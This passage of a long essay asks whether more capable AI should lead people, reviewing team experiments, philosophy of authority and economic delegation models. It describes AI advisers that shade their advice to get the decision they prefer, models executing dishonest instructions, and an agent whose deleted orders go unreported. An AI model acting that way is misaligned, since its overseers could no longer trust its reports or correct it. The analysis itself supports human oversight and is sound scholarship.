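| A network trained on which player's moves had led to better results | 0.54 |
| A program that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 at its deepest setting playing its own moves. As a manager, it barely got the team to 0.5, and a network that nobody had taught chess did better. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect the "curse of knowledge": the engine rates each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, but weaker players have to follow the move up. The repair agent could make the same mistake by starting a clever repair that it has to hand to the engineer halfway through.

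The experiment undermines the inference that the best player is also the best manager, but the comparison is less damaging to premise 3 than it looks. If the strong engine is available, the obvious course is to let it play, and its 0.94 beats every result in the table. The network also knew something about chess by the end, since it had learned to pay more attention to pieces under attack.

The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same. When the gap between the two was modest, either the engine or the network could still choose between their moves well enough for the team to beat Leela alone. With larger gaps, neither could. The program that simulated the rest of the game still scored much higher, by choosing Maia's move on the rare occasions when it was better. But it had an unfair advantage, because its simulations used the opponent's exact replies. Without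 that information, a team with one far stronger member may do best to let that member decide everything, even though the weaker one is sometimes right.

Language models have done well at a simpler version of this job. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. At each turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move and suggest a direction, or leave the move entirely to the person. The model could see the whole maze, but the person could see only the part nearby. The researchers varied whose figure started closer to the target.

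Three of the four models could solve nearly all such mazes alone. When their own route was shorter or the routes were equal, they moved their own figure first at least 95% of the time. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone, and it involved the person more often when the routes were equal than when the person's route was shorter. Models that are better at solving the mazes therefore seem to be better at deciding who should move, at least when that means comparing two distances.

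Four of the researchers played all the human parts over 480 games, and no person ever did the allocating, so the experiment can't show whether the model was the right one to be in charge. No model began by letting the person direct, which was reasonable because the person couldn't see the maze. The person could still refuse a suggestion.

In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human-robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people each work with a human assistant and a robot to fetch and assemble parts. The participant assigned all the jobs, shared the assigning with the robot, or left it to the robot. Teams were fastest when the robot assigned every job, and participants preferred giving up control to being part of a slower team. This is some of the most direct evidence for letting a machine direct people, but it is old,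 and it concerned scheduling, which computers had done well for decades. It doesn't show that people would accept a machine's orders about what to build.

### What people lose by deferring

These experiments mostly last an hour or a day, so they don't show what happens to people who rely on AI for months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that had started using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics started using it and in 22.4% afterwards.

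The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or workload may also have changed. But the doctors were experienced and still made every decision themselves, since the AI only pointed things out. If the AI caused the drop, then a growing gap in capability between a person and an AI can come partly from the person getting worse, which makes the case for deferring to the AI look stronger than it did at the start.

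Handing a task to AI can also make people less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could leave the reporting to a machine and just tell it how much to favour profit over accuracy, more than 84% cheated. Language models also carried out openly dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

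Here the AI did what people wanted, or at least what they were willing to allow as long as they didn't have to ask for it. A manager who tells the agent to get payments working as fast as possible may be glad not to hear how many orders it deleted. Such a team would count as a success in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

### How much of the work AI leads now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how far AI leads their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The post uses "leads" for work at an automation level called AL4, where Claude takes the lead and people supervise. Claude therefore makes the decisive moves and perhaps directs the work, but the supervisors have the final say. Anthropic notes that it used its own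 models to make the ratings, so an outsider might arrive at a different number.

OpenAI's results suggest that the supervisors may still have a lot to do. Help Net Security, a news site, reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the company's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That figure leaves out failed tasks. It also doesn't distinguish a one-line answer to an agent's question from an hour spent fixing its work, so it doesn't show whether the human or the agent was leading.

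Both figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and both will soon be out of date. But they describe a capability gap that still varies within a single job. An agent that can work for most of a day without help may be far ahead of its supervisor for five hours and get stuck in the sixth. A rule that gives the whole task to the more capable party would give it to the agent, and on OpenAI's figures many of those tasks might then have failed. The supervisor's final say was useful, at least in September 2026, because somebody used it at the right moment.

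### Goals that the researchers had already set

In all of these experiments, someone other than the participants had decided what counted as success. The maze had a target, the doctors' cases had correct diagnoses, chess has checkmate, and even the product ideas were evaluated by judges. The results are therefore evidence about who should make decisions within a task, but not about who should choose the task or decide what to sacrifice for it.

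In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose letting advanced AI change operational goals as needed, while people set the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions, however capable the AI becomes. They argue for this division as a principle and don't test it. It also isn't always clear which goals are operational. For example, restoring payments quickly seems operational, but not if the quickest way loses customers' orders.

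Researchers could try to extend the experiments to goals by letting an AI choose them for some teams and people choose them for others, then comparing the teams after a year. But they would need a measure, such as profit or how satisfied everyone was, and choosing that measure would mean choosing a goal for both groups.

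## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Premise 3 can also mean that the less capable members of a team have a duty to obey the most capable one. Experiments and scores in a maze or a chess match can show who performs better, but not that this duty exists. Philosophers have argued about such a duty for more than two thousand years, often using ships and doctors as examples.

### The navigator and the port

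In *The Republic*, Plato imagines a ship whose captain (the Greek word also means shipowner) is bigger and stronger than his crew but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the captain and help themselves to the stores. A true navigator has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Plato thinks cities treat philosophers the same way. He adds that a navigator shouldn't have to beg for the helm, because people who need help should seek it, as the sick go to a doctor.

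Few readers would want the sailors to steer. The standard reply is that the navigator knows how to reach a port but not which port to choose. He may know the best route to Egypt, but he can't learn from the stars whether the ship should go there to sell its cargo or turn for home because a sailor's child is ill. The online shop had the same problem with its hour of lost orders.

Plato would not have accepted this reply. His philosophers know the truth about beauty, goodness and justice and can consult it, so they also know which ports are worth reaching. He requires them to be truthful, temperate and free of greed too. The standard reply would be much weaker against anyone who really had all this knowledge and virtue. Defenders of AI leadership therefore need Plato's larger claim, that the AI will know better what is worth doing. The ship analogy doesn't support that claim, because everyone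 aboard already wants to arrive somewhere.

Plato also worried about how his rulers would be brought up. He thought the most gifted minds become the worst if they are badly educated, because great crimes require a strong nature. He describes a teacher who studies the moods of a huge beast, learns what pleases it and calls that good. When developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, there is some danger that it will likewise learn what pleases people and present that as good.

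### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz first set out the most influential modern theory of authority in the 1980s. He calls it the service conception because, in his view, an authority exists to serve the people under it. Peter (2019) explains the main steps in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*.

Raz first argues that an authority should base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the people it instructs. He calls this the dependence thesis. For example, a doctor should prescribe what is good for the patient's health, not what earns the doctor a bonus.

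Under the normal justification thesis, A normally has legitimate authority over B if B would act better on B's own reasons by following A's instructions than by working out what to do alone.

Under the pre-emption thesis, A's instruction replaces the reasons it rests on, and B shouldn't weigh it alongside them. If two neighbours take a dispute over a fence to an arbitrator, they can't treat her ruling as one more argument and carry on quarrelling. She has already considered their arguments, so weighing them again alongside her ruling would count them twice.

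In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added an independence condition to his theory. The condition limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Nothing in these steps requires the authority to be human, so the theory is the best philosophical support for AI authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, describes two further practical requirements that Raz places on anyone who claims authority. They must be able to communicate their instructions to the people concerned, and those people must be able to tell what the instructions are without weighing up the reasons again. An AI that tells a patient to take one tablet each morning meets both requirements, but one that only lists the considerations on each side does not, because it hasn't given an instruction.

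Being right by chance doesn't give someone legitimate authority either. Peter imagines an emergency on a plane in which a panicking flight attendant yells random orders that happen to get everyone out. The passengers are lucky to follow him, but Peter denies that he has legitimate authority, because he has no idea what they have reason to do.

### Medication and marriage

Suppose a roofer with high blood pressure, who already takes several other medicines, asks an AI adviser which of two new drugs would suit him better. On questions like this, he chooses correctly 70% of the time by reading leaflets, while the adviser is right 90% of the time.

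The adviser meets the dependence thesis if it considers the roofer's kidneys, his other tablets and the danger of getting dizzy on a roof. If it favours a drug because its developer has a deal with the manufacturer, it fails, even if the drug is fairly good. The normal justification thesis seems to hold because 90% is better than 70%. Under pre-emption, if the roofer has read that one drug reacts badly with his other tablets, he shouldn't count that against the drug again, because the adviser has already considered it. The independence condition is also easy to meet, since he wants the right drug much more than he wants to pick it himself.

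But this conclusion covers only one person and one subject. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) defines an expert relative to both. If the roofer's neighbour is a pharmacologist who gets 95% of these questions right, she has no reason to defer to his adviser. The adviser's skill with drugs also gives the roofer no reason to let it choose his pension.

Even on the question about drugs, the adviser can't settle everything by predicting well. One drug may prevent more strokes but leave the patient tired every afternoon, and he has to decide how much an energetic afternoon is worth to him. In a related example from Viehoff, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger what to do. She ought to follow his orders, but only because she already had a duty to save the sick passenger. The doctor need not be an expert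 on whether she has that duty.

Now suppose the roofer asks which of two women he should propose to, and the adviser can predict better than he can which marriage would last. He might do better by following its advice, but the independence condition probably fails. Viehoff gives romantic choices as an example of decisions where acting on one's own judgement can matter more than getting the answer right. His wife might also be unhappy to learn that he proposed to her because the adviser told him to.

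Many people have married happily after their parents chose for them, and a defender of AI authority can point to them. Their happiness suggests that the value of choosing for oneself varies from person to person. The roofer must therefore first decide whether he wants to make this choice himself, and a good record of predicting divorces doesn't qualify the adviser to decide that for him.

The independence condition protects people more at home than at work. The engineer may take pride in her repairs, but it hardly matters to the shop whether its staff used their own judgement to configure a server. Raz's theory therefore allows AI more authority at work than in private life. But that authority has to be justified separately for each kind of decision, so the theory doesn't support the general conclusion that AI should lead.

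### The expert and the boss

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones to make, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He argues that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill. Similarly, Scott Hershovitz, in *The Role of Authority*, argues that being able to do what an authority does is not enough to make someone an authority.

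Rule by experts is hard to justify partly because people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund asks us to suppose that one religion is true. If those who know the truth should rule, its followers should govern everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the followers know anything special. Most of us think this doubt is enough to deny the followers a right to rule, even if the doubters are mistaken.

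Estlund requires that the justification for a government be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. If everybody had to accept it, a single Nazi could veto any government. He disqualifies the crazy and the vicious, including people who want their own race to rule others, but a view doesn't have to be true to be qualified.

He still thinks accuracy matters. A coin toss is fair, but nobody thinks it could settle the law as well as a vote. He compares democracy to a jury trial. The verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right, so the jailer may not free a prisoner just because he privately knows better. If he is right, a fairly reliable procedure that people can accept may have authority while a more accurate expert has none, which contradicts premise 3 in public life.

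In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that appealing to general acceptability came close to a circular defense of democracy. His first point is a good objection to majority rule for its own sake, but Estlund doesn't defend that. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, and Viehoff notes that other critics have doubted whether there is a principled way to tell qualified views from the rest.

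Suppose an AI has publicly forecast inflation better than any central bank for twenty years. Anyone who denies that it forecasts better is contradicting the record, and perhaps we could disqualify that view. But a person could accept every forecast and still object to the AI deciding how much unemployment the country should tolerate to keep prices stable, and that objection seems qualified on almost any definition. Estlund's requirement is therefore a stronger barrier to AI choosing a country's goals than to officials relying on it for facts.

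The requirement also applies less strongly inside a company. Estlund is writing about states, which most people never agreed to obey, whereas the engineer agreed to take her job. If her employer made the agent her supervisor, she might have a duty to follow its instructions, but that duty would come from her contract and whatever rights the employer has over its business.

Viehoff separates two claims that arguments for rule by experts tend to confuse. One is that people should obey someone because she is an expert. The other is that an organisation should give its positions of authority to experts. If a company mistakenly appoints the weaker of two candidates, that candidate still has the authority, although the stronger one has grounds for complaint. Premise 3 is much easier to defend as advice about whom to appoint, but then someone other than the AI has to make the appointment. The same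 is true in law, where, according to *The Death of the Legal Author*, an authority's status always depends on a rule that confers the power.

### Who answers to whom

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the normal justification thesis offers reasons of the wrong kind. If a rich uncle promises a roofer £1,000 for treating a postman as his boss, the roofer has a reason to do so, but the postman still isn't his boss. Darwall thinks good results likewise give people a reason to treat someone as an authority without making that person one.

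Darwall's example, which Peter recounts, is a financial expert who tells you how to save for retirement. You would do better by following her advice, and perhaps even better by treating her as if she could give you orders. But if you ignore her and spend the money on a boat, you have been foolish and haven't wronged her. She can't hold you accountable the way an officer can a soldier. Darwall thinks all authority comes from relationships in which people can make claims on one another and answer for what they do. An elected government can fit this description even though it stands above its citizens, because they answer to one another through elections.

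An AI seems badly placed to enter such a relationship. Earp and colleagues consider whether exercising authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. They leave the question open, but point out that some people may treat an AI as having legitimate authority over them either way.

Raz conceded part of the objection in a 2010 reply that Peter quotes. He accepted that expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority over action, and said it must be combined with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism.

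Peter uses an idea from the philosopher David Enoch to explain why coordination makes a difference. If you remind me that it is my grandmother's birthday, you point out a reason to call her that I had all along. If you step onto a crossing, you change my situation, and I now have to stop my car. An adviser usually points out reasons people already have, while an authority acts more like the person stepping onto the crossing. When a government tells everyone to drive on the left, drivers who already had a reason to coordinate now have a reason to keep left.

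If three engineers and the agent are repairing the payment service together, and the agent tells one of them to leave the database alone while it restores the orders, she has a new reason to stay away. The others are relying on the plan and could fairly blame her for ruining it. This supports Raz, because the agent's instruction has changed what she ought to do. It also fits part of Darwall's view, because the engineer answers to her colleagues and not to the agent.

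On Raz's later view, the adviser had no authority over the roofer's choice of drug, however good its advice was, because the roofer was choosing alone. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, likewise says that someone who follows a doctor's advice is not obeying a command, and calls talk of "doctor's orders" a grumpy metaphor. The best case for AI authority is therefore in tasks where people need a single plan, rather than in those where AI knows most. Being the cleverest is often less important in such tasks. For example, drivers need everyone to keep to the same side of the road, but it hardly matters who picked the side.

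Skill still matters for a repair plan, though, because some plans are much worse than others. Even so, people may do better if they don't completely set aside their own reasons. Quigley, writing about the law, argues that people are likely to get better outcomes if they obey out of automatic habit, and break the habit when they have to, than if they treat the law as excluding their own reasons. The service conception justifies authority by its results, so he concludes that it doesn't support full deference. The argument applies to AI at least as well. An engineer can follow the agent's instructions by default and still stop when it tells her to delete the backups.

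### Believing an AI and obeying it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applies pre-emption to belief. She argues that if someone is reliably better than you at finding the truth about a subject, you should let their belief replace your own reasons for and against it, because adding your weaker evidence to theirs would make you wrong more often.

Authority over what someone believes is much more limited than authority over what they do. The roofer can believe everything the adviser tells him about strokes and side effects and still take the less effective drug because he prefers to be awake in the afternoons. He would still have decisions to make even if his adviser were an AI that was right about every fact.

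Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects Zagzebski's view for AI. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey had objected that pre-emption can trap people in a corrupt community, because they would have given up the reasons they might have had to question its leaders. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, since a system may give no sign of doubt when it is wrong and can influence what else its users see. Users may also assume that it has already taken into account everything they know. He thinks they should treat its output as a strong reason to be added to their other evidence.

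Some arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose the roofer's two drugs looked equally promising beforehand, and that he and the adviser make mistakes independently. If they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

He should still follow the adviser, though with less confidence. The example can also include a doctor who is right 85% of the time and whose mistakes are independent too.

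| Who disagrees with the adviser | Chance that the adviser is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody else has given an opinion | 90% |
| The roofer | 79% |
| The doctor | 61% |
| The roofer and the doctor | 41% |

The roofer will side with the adviser against the doctor if he ignores his own opinion, but he should side with the doctor if he counts it, even though he is the least reliable of the three. This holds only if he formed his opinion independently, because if he got it from the doctor, he would be counting her opinion twice.

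In practice, Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than it sounds. He would have users defer to a reliable AI by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the AI, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. The last exception is the most useful, because people often know things about themselves that they haven't told the AI. The roofer, for example, may have stopped taking one of his tablets last month. But he can use the exception only if he realises that this is relevant, and the less he knows about medicine, the less likely he is to do so.

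### How a novice finds an expert

All this assumes the roofer can tell a good adviser from a bad one. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could do this when he can't judge the subject himself. He suggested listening to how rival experts argue with each other, seeing how many other experts agree with each of them, and checking the rivals' credentials, past records, interests and biases.

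Some of the usual ways to judge an expert work badly for AI. A fluent system may argue well for a wrong answer. Agreement is evidence only if the parties reached their views at least partly on their own, so agreement among a thousand copies of one model adds little to the answer of one copy. Goldman made the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Test scores can serve as credentials if an independent body ran the tests. The developer's interests are also relevant, however clever the model is.

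Goldman thought the past record might be the best evidence, because a novice can often check a result that he couldn't have produced. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. The roofer can measure his blood pressure every week with a cheap cuff.

Viehoff makes this ability a condition of authority. He argues that a layperson benefits from obeying an expert only if he is better at identifying the expert than he is at the original question. That holds if following the wrong person always gives the wrong answer, since the roofer would then have to pick a real expert more than about 78% of the time to beat his own 70%. But even a fraud is sometimes right, which lowers the bar. Suppose the roofer picks a real expert with probability *q*, and otherwise picks a fraud who is right half the time. He is then right with probability:

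0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.4*q*

This beats his own 70% only if *q* is above 50%. If the frauds earn commission on the worse drug and are right only 30% of the time, he must pick the real expert more than two thirds of the time. Better AI helps only a little. If the real expert were right 99% of the time and the frauds half the time, he would still need to pick the real expert about 41% of the time.

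Past records are less helpful for identifying moral expertise. Viehoff argues that we can judge a shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because we can feel whether the shoes fit. But to judge someone's record on moral questions, we have to use the same moral judgement we were hoping to improve. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer looking for an AI with sound views on animals would probably choose different ones. That might be fine for personal decisions such as what to eat, but a government needs most citizens to have reason to obey the same authority. Viehoff thinks this makes it very unlikely that moral expertise could justify political rule in a society as divided as ours.

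A person can also benefit from an expert without recognising them as one. Small children obey their parents because of who they are, and usually do better for it. A shop could tell its staff to follow the agent without explaining why. This can work if the manager chose the agent well, but the manager, rather than the staff, then faces Goldman's problem.

Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can know whether an authority is legitimate as reliably as the service conception requires. Her doubt seems too strong for blood pressure, which anyone can measure with a cuff. It is more troubling for decisions that people make only once or whose results take decades to appear.

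### Public power

Several philosophers have applied these arguments to governments and companies that already use AI to make decisions about people. In a 2016 paper on "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, John Danaher built on Estlund's objection to rule by experts, arguing that a public decision is legitimate only if people have some chance to take part in it and understand it. Algorithms, he argued, could remove that chance while producing better results. He saw no easy solution, because resisting the systems would mean giving up their benefits, and adapting to them, for example by adding a human reviewer, might not restore people's understanding.

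The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes what people do with power from how they use it and who they are. A benefits office might use an AI to cut off payments to fraudsters, and every person it cut off might really be a fraudster. His *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that correct results like these leave open whether the office followed a proper procedure and had the authority to decide, so people need an explanation of more than the result. His *Automatic Authorities* (2024) adds that only those whom an institution has authorised should exercise power in it.

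One objection is that patients willingly take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Lazar replies that researchers can use randomised trials to measure how accurate medical advice is, but that many other uses of power can't be tested this way. For example, no trial can show whether a platform has struck the right balance between free speech and politeness.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that when a system can't give reasons people can follow, even its correct decisions look arbitrary, and that agencies which drop explanations and appeals weaken their own right to govern. Whether people accept an arrangement is a different question from whether they should. But an authority that people regard as arbitrary will have trouble coordinating them, and coordination was the best reason for giving AI authority.

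Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests these theories on a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. He uses six requirements, including legitimacy, accountability and people's ability to correct or shut down the system, and finds that such an AI would fail four. He thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures by limiting the AI's area of responsibility and making the arrangement more resilient. He considers the other two deeper. Citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its decisions, so they would live at its mercy even if it always treated them well.

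Rost's standard is demanding. He treats failing any one of his six requirements as disqualifying, and admits that central banks and courts don't satisfy them all perfectly. But he makes a useful argument that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Raz's theory comes closest to doing without this assumption, because it doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning. They must still be able to judge its record, though, and Rost thinks a wide enough gap in ability threatens even that.

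How well a person can check an adviser's advice depends more on the subject than on how much more the adviser knows. A roofer who follows advice on lowering his blood pressure can check the result with a cuff, however intelligent the adviser becomes. If the adviser also tells him he would have a better life as a teacher, he can teach for a year and see whether he is happier, but he will never know how that year would have gone if he had kept roofing. A year of following the adviser may also have changed his tastes, and so how he judges the result.

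## When handing over a decision pays

A manager who has the right to make a decision may let an AI make it because she expects a better result, even if knowing better gives the AI no right to command. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly with bosses and employees in mind. They model what the other party knows separately from what it is trying to achieve, and premise 2 concerns only what it knows.

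### Renting servers for tomorrow

Suppose the online shop rents servers every evening for the next day. The need can be anything from 0, the quietest day anyone expects, to 1, the busiest, and every level is equally likely. The manager can't predict tomorrow's need, but the shop's AI can forecast it exactly. Too few servers make the site slow, and too many waste money. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

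The AI's developer trained it mainly to prevent outages, so it aims too high. When the right number is θ, it aims for θ + b, where b is how far its aim differs from the manager's. This gap isn't a forecasting mistake, because the AI identifies the right number correctly and still aims higher.

Bengt Holmström introduced this model in 1984, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes its standard form. If the manager decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she leaves the choice to the AI, she loses b² every day. Full delegation therefore gives her a smaller average loss only if b is below 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

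She could also ask the AI for advice and decide for herself. But if she believed whatever number the AI gave her, it could get the decision it prefers by adding b to the true number. She would then learn to subtract b, and the AI would have to add more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that only vague advice is credible in this situation. In effect, the adviser reports which of several ranges contains the true number.

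When b is 0.1, two ranges are possible. The AI says "quiet" if the need is below 0.3 and "busy" if it is above, and the manager rents the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to lie when the need is lower or higher. Her average loss is 0.031, much less than if she guessed but about three times the 0.010 she would lose by letting the AI choose.

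When b is 0.3, the AI's advice is useless. Wherever they set the cutoff for "busy", the AI would gain by saying "busy" on days just below it, so the manager would learn to ignore it. She is then back to guessing, with a loss of 0.083. Her loss from delegating would be 0.090, so she does slightly better by guessing, even though the AI forecasts perfectly.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should prefer delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to her own uncertainty. This is a good argument for letting a knowledgeable AI decide even if its aims differ somewhat from the principal's. But it doesn't cover every kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* models a choice between approving a project and turning it down, like the engineer's choice about the rebuild. In that model, advice and delegation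 can lead to the same outcome when the principal has no information of her own.

The argument also assumes that the AI words its advice to get the decision it prefers. If it reported its forecast honestly, regardless of how many it would have rented itself, the manager could rent exactly the right number and lose nothing. This is why it matters so much that, as Drexler points out, a system can rank options without being rewarded for what the client picks. If developers can build AI that is honest about facts, people have much less reason to let it decide, except where they are too slow to decide themselves.

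### Giving the AI a limit

In Holmström's model, the manager usually does best by letting the AI choose any number up to a cap. With the loss in this example, the best cap is 1 − b. The AI gets its way whenever the need is below 1 − 2b, and she loses b² on those days. On busier days it rents 1 − b, the most it may, and is off by at most b in either direction. Her average loss is:

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

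| Divergence b | Manager guesses | Manager decides after advice | AI decides freely | AI decides up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the AI's aims diverge from the manager's by 0.3, free delegation and advice both fail, but a cap of 0.7 cuts the loss by about a third compared with guessing. The cap works because the AI always errs in the same direction. It prevents the AI from renting the most expensive numbers, which it would choose too often, but lets it choose freely on quiet days, when its knowledge is useful. The further the AI's aims diverge, the lower the cap should be. At a divergence of 0.5, the cap leaves the AI no choice, so the manager might as well decide herself.

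To set a useful cap, the manager has to know whether the AI is biased toward renting too many servers or too few. If it rented too few because its developer had trained it to save money, a cap of 0.7 would have no effect, and she would need to set a minimum instead.

Companies often prefer a different safeguard, letting the agent propose anything and having a person approve or refuse it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This is probably because the agent starts proposing what will get approved instead of what it thinks is best. But his result is about a principal who knows much less than the agent, so an engineer who can see that the backups are missing has a good reason to keep her veto.

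### More capability with the same aims

Real forecasts contain errors. If the AI's errors are random and average out to zero, the manager's average loss from full delegation is b² + e, where e is the average squared error. A more capable AI has a smaller e, but nothing in the model makes its b smaller.

If b is 0.1, an old model with an e of 0.08 would give her a loss of 0.09, so she should guess. A new model with an e of 0.01 would give her a loss of 0.02, so she should let it decide. Here premise 2 holds as its defenders intend, because better forecasting is a sufficient reason to hand over the decision. But if b is 0.3, the same improvement reduces her loss from 0.17 to 0.10, and even a perfect forecaster would leave her with a loss of 0.09, so no increase in capability makes it sensible to let that AI decide freely.

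A more capable AI would probably also understand better what the manager wants, which would remove any divergence caused by misunderstanding. But b is the divergence that remains after that, like the faulty steering in Shapira's comparison of an AI to a car.

Greater expertise can even leave the principal worse off. Anesi and Seidmann compare an expert with an amateur who has the same bias but can't tell some situations apart. The expert is better if the bias is small, and neither is useful if it is very large. In between, some amateur always serves the principal better than the expert.

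The server example shows this. With b at 0.3, the manager loses 0.054 with the expert AI under the best cap. Suppose she instead uses a cruder system that can tell only whether tomorrow's need will be above or below 0.5, and lets it rent either 0.30 or 0.81. On a quiet day it expects an average need of 0.25, so it aims for 0.55, which is slightly closer to 0.30. It therefore picks 0.30 on quiet days and 0.81 on busy ones, and she loses only 0.024. Given the same two options, the expert would pick 0.81 whenever the need was above about 0.26, and she would lose 0.068. She loses more because the expert can identify the quiet days on which 0.81 is closer to its target.

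Instead of buying a worse AI, the manager could get this result by giving the good one a forecast of just "quiet" or "busy". When divergence is moderate, she may do better by withholding some relevant information from the AI, even though people who want AI to have the final say usually want it fully informed.

### When nobody knows b

The classic models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI. In the server example, uncertainty about b raises the expected loss from delegating. If the manager thinks b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, its average is 0.25, which is below the limit of 0.289. But she would lose nothing if b is 0 and 0.25 if b is 0.5, so she should expect to lose 0.125 by delegating, 1.5 times what she would expect to lose by guessing.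 Because the loss grows with the square of b, large divergences add disproportionately to the expected loss.

She can reduce this uncertainty by comparing what the AI rented with what the shop turned out to need. After a month, she would have a fair idea of b, but only because the decision comes up every day and she soon sees the result.

People may also misjudge b by assuming that an AI's preferences resemble their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models someone who underestimates the gap by a fixed proportion. If the manager thinks the gap is half its true size, she will keep delegating until the true gap reaches 0.577, twice the sensible limit. At that point she loses 0.333 a day, four times what she would lose by guessing.

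Herrmann and colleagues ask what someone would have to believe about an AI to let it make every decision that might come up. If the AI shares her values, she must trust its expectations totally, meaning that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect that too. If its values may differ from hers, she must also believe that she would agree with its preferences between any two courses of action once she knew its beliefs and values. Hardly anyone is in a position to believe this of an AI or a colleague.

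Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from the paper, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The AI's forecast is 60% on days when it will certainly rain and 40% on days when it certainly won't. If she only has to accept or refuse a bet on rain, she should let the AI decide, whatever the odds. This holds even though she thinks its forecasts are far too timid and would sometimes disagree with its decision after hearing them.

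Herrmann and colleagues also consider an AI's reach, meaning the options and situations that its abilities open up. A highly capable AI may be able to negotiate high-stakes deals that the manager would never have entered, or manipulate people in ways she can't. Its record on her old problems is then a weaker guide to how it will do, because it will be facing different ones. Greater reach can make it worth accepting an AI whose aims differ somewhat from hers, but it can also bring worse problems than the ones she delegated.

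### The right to decide and the time to use it

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use "formal authority" for authority and "real authority" for control. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate some possible projects. If the boss finds out which project is best for her, she picks it. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

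In an invented example that shows how much the final say is worth, the manager's favourite project would bring the shop 100 and the agent's favourite would bring it 80. The agent has a 90% chance of finding out what the projects are worth, and the manager has a 50% chance.

If the manager has the final say: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 80 = 86

If the agent has the final say: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 77

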